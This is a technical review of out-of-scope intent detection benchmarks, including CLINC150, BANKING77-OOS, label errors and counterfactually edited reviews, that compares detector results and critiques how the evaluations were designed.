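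Researchers have classified CLINC150 in opposite ways. Zhang and colleagues call its out-of-scope queries out-of-domain and easy to tell from the known intents. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which tests a way to confine a language model to chosen subjects, uses the dataset as a near-OOD test because its in-scope and out-of-scope queries share a style but differ in meaning. Both descriptions are reasonable, because how close the out-of-scope queries are to the known intents depends on what the assistant supports.

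Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured this effect by training classifiers on subsets of the intents. Compared with three intents, training on 20 cut the distance between an out-of-scope query and the nearest intent's centre by 20%, and training on all 150 cut it by 37%. Some decrease is expected because each added intent is another centre that might be the closest. But an assistant with more intents has more ways to mistake an unsupported request for a supported one.

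CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are therefore close to the in-scope ones in style and setting, and somewhat close in subject if the assistant covers all ten domains. For the bank's assistant, they have very little overlap in subject. To test that assistant on in-domain out-of-scope requests, researchers have to split the 150 intents themselves, as Zhang and colleagues later did.

### The results of 2019

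Larson and colleagues compared three ways to catch out-of-scope queries. They trained a classifier with the out-of-scope examples as a 151st intent, set a threshold on a classifier's MSP, and used one classifier to decide whether a query was in scope and then another to choose its intent.

The table gives the results for the first two methods, in percent. In-scope accuracy is the share of supported requests assigned the right intent, and recall is the share of out-of-scope queries detected. The columns for the 151st intent use the standard 100 out-of-scope training examples, except where the heading gives 250.

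| Classifier (2019) | 151st intent: in-scope accuracy | 151st intent: recall | 151st intent: recall with 250 examples | Threshold: in-scope accuracy | Threshold: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText (averaged word embeddings) | 89.0 | 9.7 | 32.2 | 88.6 | 28.3 |
| SVM (linear, on word counts) | 91.0 | 14.5 | 29.8 | 88.2 | 18.0 |
| CNN (convolutional network) | 91.2 | 18.9 | 34.2 | 90.9 | 30.9 |
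| DialogFlow (Google's platform) | 91.7 | 14.0 | 28.5 | 90.8 | 26.7 |
| Rasa (another platform) | 91.5 | 45.3 | 66.0 | 90.9 | 31.2 |
| MLP (small network on sentence embeddings) | 93.5 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| BERT (pretrained language model) | 96.9 | 40.3 | 59.2 | 96.2 | 52.3 |

BERT sorted supported requests most accurately but still missed about half of the unsupported ones. Rasa achieved the highest recall in any experiment, 66.0%, when trained on 250 out-of-scope examples. Every classifier improved with the extra examples, although such examples are expensive to collect for the reasons above.

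The two-stage method did no better. One version added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the 250 out-of-scope training queries. BERT's recall was 40.4 and the MLP's was 32.4, both well below their recall when the same 250 queries were treated as a 151st intent. The models may have learned to recognise encyclopaedic prose, which doesn't help when unsupported requests are written in the same style as supported ones. But the SVM and the CNN improved, so this explanation doesn't fit every model.

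The SVM uses only word counts, so it also serves as a rough surface baseline. Trained to separate 1,000 in-scope queries from 250 out-of-scope ones, it identified 32.2% of the out-of-scope test queries. The word-count oracle in the previous section separated most pairs of datasets almost perfectly. That oracle used far more labelled examples and was scored with a different metric, but the gap suggests that no single difference in vocabulary separates CLINC150's in-scope and out-of-scope queries.

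### Why recall was so low

The recall figures depend heavily on where the team set the threshold. They chose the value with the best validation score across all intents, counting out-of-scope as an intent. Only 100 of the 3,100 validation queries, or 3%, were out-of-scope. If the score was plain accuracy, a threshold that caught all 100 but rejected 4% of the supported requests would have lowered it. The selection rule would therefore have favoured a detector that rejects few queries, and BERT kept an in-scope accuracy of 96.2%.

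The set looks much easier under AUROC, which needs no threshold. Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on only five or ten examples per intent. They compared confidence scores with embedding distances, which Larson and colleagues had not tested. FPR95 here is the share of in-scope queries that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the out-of-scope ones.

| Score | AUROC, 5 examples | FPR95, 5 examples | AUROC, 10 examples | FPR95, 10 examples |
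|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.1 | 25.2 | 95.3 | 20.1 |
| Energy | 95.0 | 21.9 | 96.0 | 18.5 |
| Mahalanobis, standard covariance | 94.3 | 23.1 | 96.1 | 18.0 |
| Mahalanobis, adjusted covariance | 94.8 | 21.9 | 96.1 | 18.1 |

The adjusted version blends the estimated covariance matrix with a simpler one, because a few hundred examples are too few to estimate a 768 × 768 matrix reliably. The choice of score hardly matters on this set, since energy and the adjusted Mahalanobis distance are almost level and MSP is about a point behind in AUROC. MSP reached only 78.9 on Arora and colleagues' HuffPost split, with a classifier trained on far more text per class.

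Even with an AUROC of 96, catching 95% of the unsupported requests would mean rejecting almost one in five of the requests the assistant could have handled.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) used the same 1,000 out-of-scope test queries and the same two measures. They trained their classifiers with the 250 out-of-scope examples. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, no training examples, only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope".

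| System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2019 | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Logistic regression on weighted word counts, 2026 | 90.7 | 36.4 |
| RoBERTa, 2026 | 96.0 | 58.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 2026 | 89.2 | 85.6 |

A standard fine-tuned classifier did no better in 2026 than in 2019. Claude caught far more of the unsupported requests, and Rodrigues and Vas attribute this to its knowledge of the world. They call the in-scope accuracies comparable, but Claude's is almost seven points below RoBERTa's.

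Claude also rejects queries more readily than RoBERTa. The reported F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests and RoBERTa about ten. RoBERTa would catch more out-of-scope queries if it rejected as many supported ones as Claude does. Rodrigues and Vas did not test RoBERTa at that setting or report out-of-scope results for any embedding distance, so the size of Claude's real advantage is unknown.

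*Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026) reports higher recall on a different task. Its system uses language models to derive categories from the unlabelled queries, then assigns each query to a category or to "Out of scope". It rejected 891 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries and wrongly rejected 96 of the 4,500 in-scope ones. But it built its categories from the test queries, which an assistant in use could not do.

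*DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025) reports still higher scores on CLINC150, with F1 of 92.5 to 98.6 for unknown queries, but it uses a different test. The unknown queries in this test are all 1,200 out-of-scope queries plus those from some of the 150 intents, which were held out. In the version with the highest score, 80% of the test queries are unknown, so a system that rejected everything would get an F1 of 89.

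On the original test, a fine-tuned classifier at its usual setting misses about 40% of out-of-scope queries, while the language-model systems miss 11% to 14%, though not all of these misses are model errors.

### Label errors

Löwe and Silcock found that some disagreements with the labels were due to labeling errors in the dataset. The out-of-scope half includes "give me the weather forecast for today", although weather is one of the 150 intents. Some out-of-scope queries are also labeled as in-scope. Five requests to change the name on a credit card account are labeled as requests to change a PIN, and three queries about a lost school report card, such as "my report card was lost help!", are labeled as reports of a lost bank card.

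The report-card queries look like worker mistakes that the team meant to move to the out-of-scope data. They share almost all their important words with a supported intent but mean something else, so they would have been some of the hardest and most useful out-of-scope queries in the set. Because they are still labelled in-scope, a detector that correctly flags them as out-of-scope gets a lower score.

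Other cases depend on how broadly one reads an intent. CLINC150 puts "How can i unfreeze my bank account" under the intent for blocked accounts, but Löwe and Silcock's system had described its matching category as asking why an account is blocked, and rejected the query. A person checking the labels would also have to decide how broadly to read many of the 150 intents.

CLINC150 has few known labelling errors. *Azimuth* (2022), which presents a tool for analysing the errors of text classifiers, describes the data as relatively clean and reports 18 mislabelled examples in the evaluation set and 25 in the training set. These counts are a minimum, because the tool looked only for examples that had no close neighbours or whose nearest neighbours had other labels. Four of the mislabelled examples had the label "change accent" where "change account" was meant.

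Clinc lists no corrections in the repository's documentation, and no one appears to have published a check of all 1,200 out-of-scope queries against the 150 intents. Without such a check, a difference of a point or two between the best systems could come from mislabeled queries.

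## Intents held out of one service domain: BANKING77-OOS and CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS

Most unsupported requests to a bank's assistant will be about banking, but very few of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are. Zhang and colleagues built two test sets to fill this gap. They removed some intents from a collection of banking queries, trained a classifier on the rest, and used the queries from the removed intents as in-domain out-of-scope requests. Every query in such a test concerns the same kind of service, so a detector can't do well just by flagging queries that aren't about banking.

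### Which intents they held out

CLINC-Single-Domain-OOS has two tests, one for CLINC150's Banking domain and one for its Credit cards domain. Zhang and colleagues held out five of the 15 intents in each domain, deliberately choosing ones that resembled some of the ten they kept. The table pairs each of six held-out intents with the in-scope intent that looks closest to it.

| Domain | Held out | Closest intent still in scope |
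|---|---|---|
| Banking | freeze account | account blocked |
| Banking | bill due | bill balance |
| Banking | minimum payment | pay bill |
| Credit cards | improve credit score | credit score |
| Credit cards | rewards balance | redeem rewards |
| Credit cards | report lost card | damaged card |

The second test set, BANKING77-OOS, comes from BANKING77, a collection of about 13,000 banking customer-service queries with 77 intents. Zhang and colleagues held out 27 intents and kept 50. They state twice that they picked the 27 at random, but a later review, *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (Atuhurra, Kamigaito and colleagues, 2024), describes them as semantically similar to the others, as if the team had chosen them for that reason.

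Choosing the held-out intents at random still produces confusable pairs, because 77 intents about one service are bound to be similar. For example, "card delivery estimate" is held out while "card arrival" is in scope. But random choice doesn't guarantee that every held-out intent has a close match in scope. Since 50 of the other 76 intents stayed in scope, a held-out intent's closest match had about a two-in-three chance of being among them. "Getting virtual card" and "get disposable virtual card" are both held out, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a detector can tell them apart.

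For comparison, Zhang and colleagues also tested each classifier on CLINC150's 1,000 out-of-scope test queries, which they call out-of-domain. These queries come from the same source as the in-scope ones in the CLINC tests, but not in the BANKING77 test. BANKING77's queries have capitals and question marks, which CLINC150's lack, and they are longer. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports averages of 11.9 words for BANKING77 and 8.3 for CLINC150. Unless Zhang and colleagues normalised the text, which they don't mention doing, part of the out-of-domain shift in BANKING77-OOS is a background shift.

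### In-domain queries are harder to catch

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained encoders BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT, a version of BERT with extra training on task-oriented dialogue. They fine-tuned each encoder on only five or ten examples per in-scope intent and no out-of-scope examples. The detector rejected a query if its MSP was below a threshold, which they chose to maximize the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall on development data. That data included queries from the held-out intents, so they tuned the threshold on examples of intents that were supposed to be unfamiliar to the classifier.

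This rule gives equal weight to accuracy and recall, even when out-of-scope queries are rare. It therefore rejects more queries than the rule Larson and colleagues seem to have used, and has higher recall. The table gives RoBERTa's results in percent, with the in-domain figure first and the out-of-domain figure second. Precision is the share of rejected queries that were out of scope.

| Test set | Examples per intent | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision |
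|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 5 | 83.8 / 83.8 | 78.4 / 97.0 | 78.6 / 92.9 |
| Banking | 10 | 76.6 / 89.2 | 86.4 / 95.6 | 72.7 / 95.4 |
| Credit cards | 5 | 64.5 / 81.2 | 86.8 / 96.7 | 63.3 / 91.4 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 81.0 / 87.5 | 83.9 / 94.6 | 75.8 / 94.0 |
| BANKING77-OOS | 5 | 43.0 / 62.1 | 83.1 / 93.9 | 46.3 / 68.7 |
| BANKING77-OOS | 10 | 59.7 / 70.3 | 79.1 / 94.0 | 55.8 / 73.3 |

On BANKING77-OOS with ten examples per intent, RoBERTa caught 94.0% of the out-of-domain queries but only 79.1% of the unsupported banking queries. The recall and precision figures imply that it also wrongly rejected about 680 of the 2,000 supported queries in the in-domain test, compared with about 340 in the out-of-domain test.

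The in-scope accuracies differ because Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for each kind of query. A real assistant uses one threshold, since either kind could arrive next. With the out-of-domain threshold, RoBERTa would have rejected fewer queries, so it would probably have caught fewer than 79.1% of the in-domain ones. The 15-point difference in recall therefore probably understates the gap under a single threshold.

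In 11 of the 30 comparisons in the paper, the in-scope accuracy and its spread are identical for both kinds of query, so the model and threshold were almost certainly the same. Recall was 8 to 19 points lower on in-domain queries in all 11. In one of these cases, RoBERTa on Banking with five examples missed about 22% of the in-domain queries and 3% of the out-of-domain ones.

Precision is harder to compare because it depends on how many out-of-scope queries a test contains. Each CLINC test has 500 in-scope queries, 350 in-domain out-of-scope queries and 1,000 out-of-domain ones. On Banking with five examples, RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 75 in-scope queries in both the in-domain and out-of-domain tests. Its precision was 78.6% on in-domain queries and 92.9% on out-of-domain ones. Almost all of this difference comes from the number of out-of-scope queries, since with 1,000 in-domain ones,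 the same recall and the same 75 wrong rejections, in-domain precision would have been 784 / (784 + 75), or about 91%.

On BANKING77-OOS, precision is lower for in-domain out-of-scope queries than for out-of-domain ones because the detector rejects more supported requests and catches fewer unsupported ones. The number of queries can't explain the gap. The full BANKING77 test set has 3,080 queries and 2,000 are in scope, which leaves 1,080 in-domain out-of-scope queries, slightly more than the 1,000 out-of-domain ones.

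### Whether the best encoder changes

Out-of-scope recall alone is a poor way to rank the encoders. With ten examples per intent, ALBERT had the highest recall of the five on in-domain BANKING77 queries, 87.6%, but it got only 27.3% of the in-scope queries right. A fairer ranking uses the sum that the team tuned for, in-scope accuracy plus out-of-scope recall, on which a detector that rejected everything would score 100. The table gives this sum for ten examples per intent, with in-domain first and out-of-domain second.

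| Encoder | Banking | Credit cards | BANKING77-OOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 155.4 / 168.4 | 146.5 / 161.7 | 114.9 / 123.2 |
| BERT | 165.0 / 174.3 | 154.8 / 181.2 | 129.8 / 155.6 |
| ELECTRA | 164.7 / 174.3 | 164.5 / 177.7 | 124.1 / 137.7 |
| RoBERTa | 163.0 / 184.8 | 164.9 / 182.1 | 138.8 / 164.3 |
| ToD-BERT | 160.2 / 182.5 | 150.8 / 182.9 | 131.2 / 155.5 |

On BANKING77-OOS, the models rank in nearly the same order in both tests. RoBERTa comes first and ALBERT last. BERT and ToD-BERT swap places, but they differ by only 0.1 in the out-of-domain test.

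On Banking, RoBERTa drops from first on out-of-domain queries to third on in-domain ones. This is weak evidence that RoBERTa is worse at in-domain detection, because the top four encoders are within five points of each other on that test and their recall figures have reported spreads of 6 to 9 points.

The ranking of ELECTRA and ToD-BERT reverses most clearly on Credit cards, where ELECTRA caught more in-domain queries and ToD-BERT caught more out-of-domain queries. ELECTRA's in-domain recall was 86.5 ± 5.8, compared with 70.2 ± 5.9 for ToD-BERT. ToD-BERT's out-of-domain recall was 96.4 ± 0.5, compared with 89.1 ± 2.2 for ELECTRA. Both differences are larger than the spreads. The ranking also reverses on Banking and in both five-example CLINC tests, although some of the in-domain differences there are small. It doesn't clearly reverse on BANKING77-OOS.

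The spreads presumably reflect variation between training runs, since the team trained each model ten times per setting. The held-out intents were the same in every run, so the spreads don't measure how much the results depend on which intents were held out. With only five held-out intents per CLINC domain, a different choice could reorder the encoders again.

All these results use MSP. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any embedding distance, so their results don't show whether the encoders miss the difference between a held-out intent and its neighbour, or represent it but the classifier's confidence doesn't reflect it. They also plotted the embeddings in two dimensions and concluded that the models had trouble with the held-out intents even with more training data, but such a plot doesn't measure detection.

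Training RoBERTa on the full training set raised its confidence on the held-out Banking intents instead of lowering it. Two methods based on contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to place similar texts close together, also showed no promising improvement.

### Masking the shared words

A held-out intent and its neighbour often share words, and a few of these may cause the classifier to confuse the two. Zhang and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, trained on all the available examples. They found the pairs of intents that the model confused most often and counted the words each pair shared, leaving out stop words such as "the". They then replaced the five most frequent shared words in the development queries with the model's mask symbol, which stands for a missing word, and ran the classifier again.

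For "bill due" and "bill balance", the five words were "bill", "pay", "need", "know" and "due". Masking them reduced one query about a due date to "i … to … what day i … to … my water …", which RoBERTa assigned to "bill balance" with 0.84 confidence. Most of the confusable pairs were still confused after masking.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that the model makes these mistakes only when those five words appear in the query. The model could still depend on other words, such as "water", which remains in the query and which a pretrained model can easily connect with bills. Masking also removed the shared words only from the test queries, so they still affected the classifier's training.

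The paper's other example, with the intents "improve credit score" and "credit score", suggests that the shared words did matter. After masking reduced a query to "i'd … to make my … … better", RoBERTa chose "credit limit change" with a confidence of 0.86. This was still wrong, but RoBERTa no longer chose "credit score".

A person couldn't tell what this second query was about, so the sensible response would be to reject it. The classifier's high confidence in a sentence that has lost most of its content is therefore a separate problem from confusing two similar intents. Masking the same number of randomly chosen words, and masking in-scope queries in the same way, would help separate the two problems, but the paper reports neither control. If confidence stayed high in both, the masking experiment would mostly show how RoBERTa handles incomplete sentences.

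### Three ways to choose the held-out classes

Researchers in intent detection usually pick a fixed share of the intents at random as known (25%, 50% or 75%), treat the others as unknown, and repeat the experiment with new random choices. Rashwan and colleagues used ten random seeds for each share. Averaging over many splits keeps the result from depending on one lucky or unlucky split, which is an advantage over the single split in BANKING77-OOS.

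However, lowering the share of known intents also makes unknown queries less likely to resemble a known intent. If an unknown intent closely resembles one other intent, that other intent is known in about 75% of the splits at the highest share but only 25% at the lowest.

Rashwan and colleagues' BANKING77 test also includes the 1,200 out-of-scope queries from CLINC150. With 40 test queries per intent, these would make up about a third of the unknown queries when 25% of the intents are known, and more than 60% when 75% are known. A high score in the 75% setting could therefore come mostly from detecting queries unrelated to banking.

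Zhan and colleagues used the same three shares on BANKING77 and included embedding-based detectors. One uses the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how sparse the training embeddings are around a query with how sparse they are around its neighbours. The table gives macro-F1, the average F1 over the known intents and an "unknown" class.

| Known intents | MSP | Softmax-trained embeddings with LOF | Zhan and colleagues' method |
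|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| 50% | 65.3 | 74.2 | 79.2 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 84.3 | 87.0 |

LOF beat MSP at every share, which suggests that embeddings may help with in-domain queries. But both detectors need a threshold, so the difference could come from the thresholds as well as the scores. Zhan and colleagues' method did best. It trains the classifier with an extra "unknown" class, whose examples are sentences from unrelated datasets and blends of embeddings from two known intents.

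These measures are weaker evidence of detection ability than they seem. At the 75% share, "unknown" is only one of 59 classes in the average, so it has little effect on the result. At the 25% share, about three quarters of the test queries are unknown, so they dominate overall accuracy. Rejecting every query would give an accuracy of about 75%, slightly above the 74.1% that Zhan and colleagues' method achieved.

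Zhang and colleagues chose the held-out CLINC intents by human judgement, which ensures that the test contains confusable pairs, and anyone can read the list and disagree with it. They don't say how many people judged similarity or what criterion they used, so another team might pick a different five. They also didn't try five dissimilar intents from the same domain, which would have measured how much the choice matters. Comparing the CLINC tests with BANKING77-OOS doesn't measure this, because each CLINC test has ten in-scope intents and BANKING77-OOS has 50. Ranking the intents by embedding similarity would be easier to reproduce, but it could bias the test if the ranking used one of the encoders being tested.

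*Text Meets Topology* uses a language model to choose which classes to hold out from seven networks of linked texts. The prompt contains the class names, their descriptions where available, and the number of classes to hold out. The model must pick either classes that are similar to some of the remaining ones or those that are most dissimilar, and return only the class numbers, without explanation. The paper's main text names the model as Claude, but the appendix names GPT-4o.

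Results for two networks of research papers, Cora and Citeseer, should show whether the similar classes are harder to detect, but the paper uses opposite names for the same classes in its list of splits and its results. The table shows both names and the AUROC of three detectors.

| Network | Held-out classes | Name in the list of splits | Name in the results | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
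| Cora | 1, 3, 4 | similar | dissimilar | 86.8 | 83.7 | 36.7 |
| Cora | 2, 5, 6 | dissimilar | similar | 78.4 | 80.4 | 47.6 |
| Citeseer | 2, 3, 4 | similar | dissimilar | 79.9 | 76.3 | 36.0 |
| Citeseer | 0, 1, 5 | dissimilar | similar | 78.9 | 73.4 | 27.0 |

MSP did 8.4 points worse on Cora's similar classes, as one would expect, if the names in the results are right, but 8.4 points better if the list of splits is right. The one-point difference on Citeseer is within the reported spread, and so is energy's difference on Cora. MSP scored 75.6 on a random choice of Citeseer classes, lower than on either of the language model's choices. So even if we knew which names were right, the results on these two networks would be weak evidence that a language model can predict which classes are hard to detect.

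Mahalanobis distance scored below 50 on all four splits, so it tended to rate the held-out papers as more familiar than the in-distribution ones. This may not hold for customer queries, because the classifier in this study also uses the links between papers.

Li and colleagues' two AG News splits, described earlier, are clearer evidence that the choice matters, because MSP did much better on the more distinct labels.

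### Label errors in BANKING77

A held-out intent is defined by its labels, so label errors make it less well defined. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, looked for mistakes in the 10,003 training queries after their classifier did unexpectedly badly on several intents. They used two automatic methods and flagged more than 1,400 queries, or 14%.

The first method, confident learning, trains a classifier on part of the data and uses its predictions to find queries in the rest that appear mislabeled. It flagged 965 queries. The second looks for pairs of queries with different labels whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85. It flagged 590 queries. Only 127 queries were on both lists, and the two methods suggested the same correction for just 80 of those.

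Ying and Thomas hadn't yet checked the flagged queries by hand, so 14% is not a measured error rate. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people review the labels that confident learning flagged in ten other datasets, and 51% were wrong. Removing the flagged queries raised the accuracy of Ying and Thomas's classifier from 88.2% to 92.4%. But they removed them from the evaluation data too, and removing difficult queries would raise accuracy even if every label were correct.

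Some of their examples are clearly mistakes, and several involve intents that Zhang and colleagues held out. "Can you tell me the status of my new card?" is labeled "lost or stolen card", and "how many days processing new card?" is labeled "contactless not working". Both labels are held out, but both questions fit "card arrival", which is in scope. If queries like these are in the test set, a detector that correctly accepts them is scored as having missed an out-of-scope request.

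Errors in the other direction can affect training, because the classifier may learn from a query that belongs to a held-out intent but has an in-scope label. With five training examples per intent, one such query would be a fifth of the examples for the intent it was mislabeled as. Label errors between two held-out intents don't affect detection, because both count as out of scope.

Some flagged pairs are correctly labelled, though. Ying and Thomas treat "Why hasn't my transfer gone through" and "Why is my transfer still pending?" as meaning the same thing, but a bank might distinguish them, since a transfer that hasn't gone through may have failed. A matched benchmark needs queries with similar wording but different correct labels, and the cosine method can't distinguish these from labelling errors. Deleting everything it flags would remove some of the best test items along with the mistakes.

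A rough calculation suggests that label errors don't explain RoBERTa's low recall on BANKING77-OOS. The calculation assumes that the test set is like the training set, that half of the flagged labels are wrong, and that the correct label is equally likely to be any other intent. Under these assumptions, about 7% of the queries with held-out labels are mislabelled, and about two thirds of those are really in scope. These make up roughly 5% of the held-out queries, but RoBERTa's recall was 15 points lower on in-domain queries than on out-of-domain ones. Real errors are probably more common between similar intents, so the true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how many similar pairs the split separates.

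## Small edits and paraphrases that separate meaning from wording

Held-out intents, like held-out topics, usually have their own vocabulary. Researchers can separate new words from new meaning by rewriting individual texts, either changing a few words to alter the meaning or changing most of the words while keeping the meaning the same.

Changing "lost" to "found" in "I lost my card yesterday" gives the bank's assistant a different request. Rewriting the sentence as "my wallet's gone and the debit card was in it" keeps the request the same. A detector of semantic shift should flag the first change and accept the second, but a detector that responds to wording will tend to do the opposite.

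A full test needs both edits that change the meaning and paraphrases that keep it. With only the first kind, a detector that flags any edited text would score well. A perfect detector of semantic shift has an AUROC near 100 on texts with a new meaning and near 50 on paraphrases, because it can't tell paraphrases from ordinary in-distribution text.

### Film reviews edited to reverse their sentiment

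Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 IMDB reviews, half positive and half negative. They gave each review to two workers, who had to make it fit the new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The team checked every result, rejected about 2%, and kept one edited version of each of 2,440 reviews.

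Some of the edits are tiny. One worker inserted "supposed", so that the world of Atlantis was only "supposed to be fantastic". Another changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

Arora and colleagues used the edited reviews as OOD text and ordinary IMDB reviews as in-distribution text. Perplexity scored 53.5, MSP scored 63.7, and their word-count oracle, which was trained with OOD labels, scored 77.5. At the threshold that caught 95% of the edited reviews, MSP wrongly flagged 82.8% of the unedited ones and perplexity wrongly flagged 93.1%. They did not test embedding distances.

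These scores may be low because there is little to detect. Both halves of the test are about evenly split between positive and negative reviews, so the edited half doesn't contain more praise or more complaint overall. The edits change how the verdict combines with the rest of the review. Kaushik and colleagues found that simple classifiers treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one, and workers leave such words alone when they reverse the verdict. An edited review is therefore more likely to praise a horror film, but plenty of unedited reviews do that too.

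A short calculation shows how much this limits detection. Suppose the text that workers leave alone points to the original sentiment with probability p. Take a detector that recognises the current sentiment perfectly and flags a review when the rest of the text points the other way. It flags a share p of the edited reviews and 1 − p of the unedited ones. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = p · p + ½ · 2p(1 − p) = p

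Kaushik and colleagues ran an experiment that gives a rough idea of p. They cut the edited passages out of the training reviews, trained classifiers on what remained, and tested them on intact reviews. Three of the simpler models reached 58% to 60% accuracy, and BERT reached 49%, no better than guessing. If p is about 0.6, this cue alone gives an AUROC of about 60.

Detectors could also use cues unrelated to sentiment, such as length. Kaushik and colleagues excluded the longest 20% of reviews before sampling, but Arora and colleagues mention no such filter for the in-distribution half. If they left the long reviews in, and editing hardly changes length, a detector that flags shorter reviews would reach an AUROC of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.

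The workers' vocabulary is another possible cue. When Kaushik and colleagues trained models to tell edited reviews from originals, BERT was right 77.3% of the time and two simple word-based models were right 67% to 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The simple models weigh each word separately, so they can't use the fact that "horror" appears next to praise. They probably relied on words that the workers used more often than the original reviewers did.

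MSP's ten-point lead over perplexity is also hard to interpret. The workers edited reviews from IMDB's training split. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned both models on that split and don't mention removing the original reviews. GPT-2 may therefore have been trained on most of the text in each edited review, which would make the review look familiar. RoBERTa may have been trained on the original review with the opposite label, which could lower its confidence on the edited version and help MSP.

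A second dataset from Kaushik and colleagues may suit this kind of test better. Workers edited one sentence in each of several thousand pairs from the inference dataset SNLI. BERT distinguished the edited pairs from the originals with 65% to 70% accuracy, close to the 66.7% that always guessing "edited" would give. Arora and colleagues didn't run their detectors on these pairs.

### When repetition looks familiar

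Arora and colleagues also tested edited pairs for natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. The in-distribution pairs come from MNLI, and the OOD pairs from a set of automatically generated "stress tests", each aimed at a known weakness of inference models. In the table of AUROCs, the first two tests change the kind of reasoning a pair requires, and the other four change only its wording.

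| Stress test | What is different about the pairs | Perplexity | MSP | Word-count oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Hypothesis contradicts the premise through an antonym | 4.5 | 55.3 | 97.3 |
| Numerical Reasoning | The answer depends on numbers | 27.5 | 75.8 | 99.7 |
| Length Mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 19.6 | 51.6 | 100.0 |
| Word Overlap | "and true is true" added once to the hypothesis | 42.4 | 61.7 | 99.8 |
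| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 44.5 | 60.5 | 99.9 |
| Spelling Errors | One misspelt word in the premise | 43.9 | 57.7 | 98.4 |

Perplexity gets 4.5 on Antonym, far below chance, because a random antonym pair looks more familiar than a random MNLI pair about 95% of the time. Reversing the perplexity score would raise the result to 95.5 on this test, but nobody running a detector would know in advance when to reverse it.

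Arora and colleagues attribute this to repetition. In an antonym pair, the premise might be "The shop was open when we arrived" and the hypothesis "The shop was closed when we arrived". After reading the premise, a language model can predict most of the hypothesis by copying.

To see the effect on perplexity, suppose that the premise and hypothesis have eight tokens each, and that the model gives every token of a fresh sentence a probability of 1/32. A pair with no repetition then has a perplexity of 32. In the antonym pair, suppose the seven copied tokens get a probability of 1/2 each and the antonym only 1/1,024. The perplexity is

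(32⁸ · 2⁷ · 1,024)^(1/16) = 2^(57/16) ≈ 12

The antonym is by far the most surprising token, but the seven predictable tokens outweigh it. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a single word with a new meaning has little effect on it.

Repetition doesn't explain every result. HANS, another set of inference pairs, also has hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise, but perplexity ranked its pairs in the right order, with an AUROC of 98.3. The sentences in HANS are built from templates, which may make them unusual enough to outweigh the repetition. The 43.9 on Spelling Errors is also odd, because a misspelling should make a text less predictable and push the AUROC above 50. The stress-test pairs may differ from the MNLI pairs in some other way.

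MSP has a different weakness. A classifier may learn from MNLI that shared words usually mean the hypothesis follows, and it will then confidently misclassify an antonym pair. Arora and colleagues give this as the reason MSP stayed close to chance on most of their challenge sets.

### Whether an edited text with a known label is OOD

Every edited film review is still positive or negative, so the right answer is one of the classifier's labels. A good classifier should give that answer, and a detector that flags the review interferes with correct classification. The same is true of antonym pairs, whose correct label, contradiction, is one of MNLI's three.

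Arora and colleagues count these texts as semantic shifts because their definition depends on the distribution of semantic features and doesn't require a new label. They want a system to abstain on challenge data because it is difficult for deployed models. Accuracies from Kaushik and colleagues show that whether this is a good reason depends on the model. They trained the review classifiers on about 19,000 original reviews and the inference classifier on the full SNLI training set of about 500,000 pairs.

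| Classifier | Task | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (word-based) | Film reviews | 84.3 | 42.8 |
| SVM (word-based) | Film reviews | 87.8 | 60.9 |
| Bi-LSTM (recurrent network) | Film reviews | 86.3 | 68.0 |
| BERT | Film reviews | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| BERT | Inference, edited hypothesis | 90.4 | 74.3 |
| BERT | Inference, edited premise | 90.4 | 54.3 |

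Naive Bayes did worse than guessing on the edited reviews, so it would be sensible for it to abstain on all of them. BERT got 88.3% of them right, so abstaining on all of them would withhold between seven and eight correct answers for each error it prevented. For BERT, the objection to calling the reviews OOD is convincing, but it is less convincing for the inference pairs with edited premises, which BERT got wrong almost half the time.

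Edited texts with known labels are therefore better for testing whether a detector can predict a classifier's mistakes. The detector would then be scored on whether it flags the texts that the classifier gets wrong, edited or not. Arora and colleagues don't report their RoBERTa classifier's accuracy on the edited reviews, so their results can't be rescored this way.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) models such an edit as a vector z that turns a positive example (x, +1) into a negative one, (x + z, −1). An ideal edit changes only the "robust" features, which determine the label, and leaves the "spurious" features, such as a film's genre, which only correlate with the label, unchanged.

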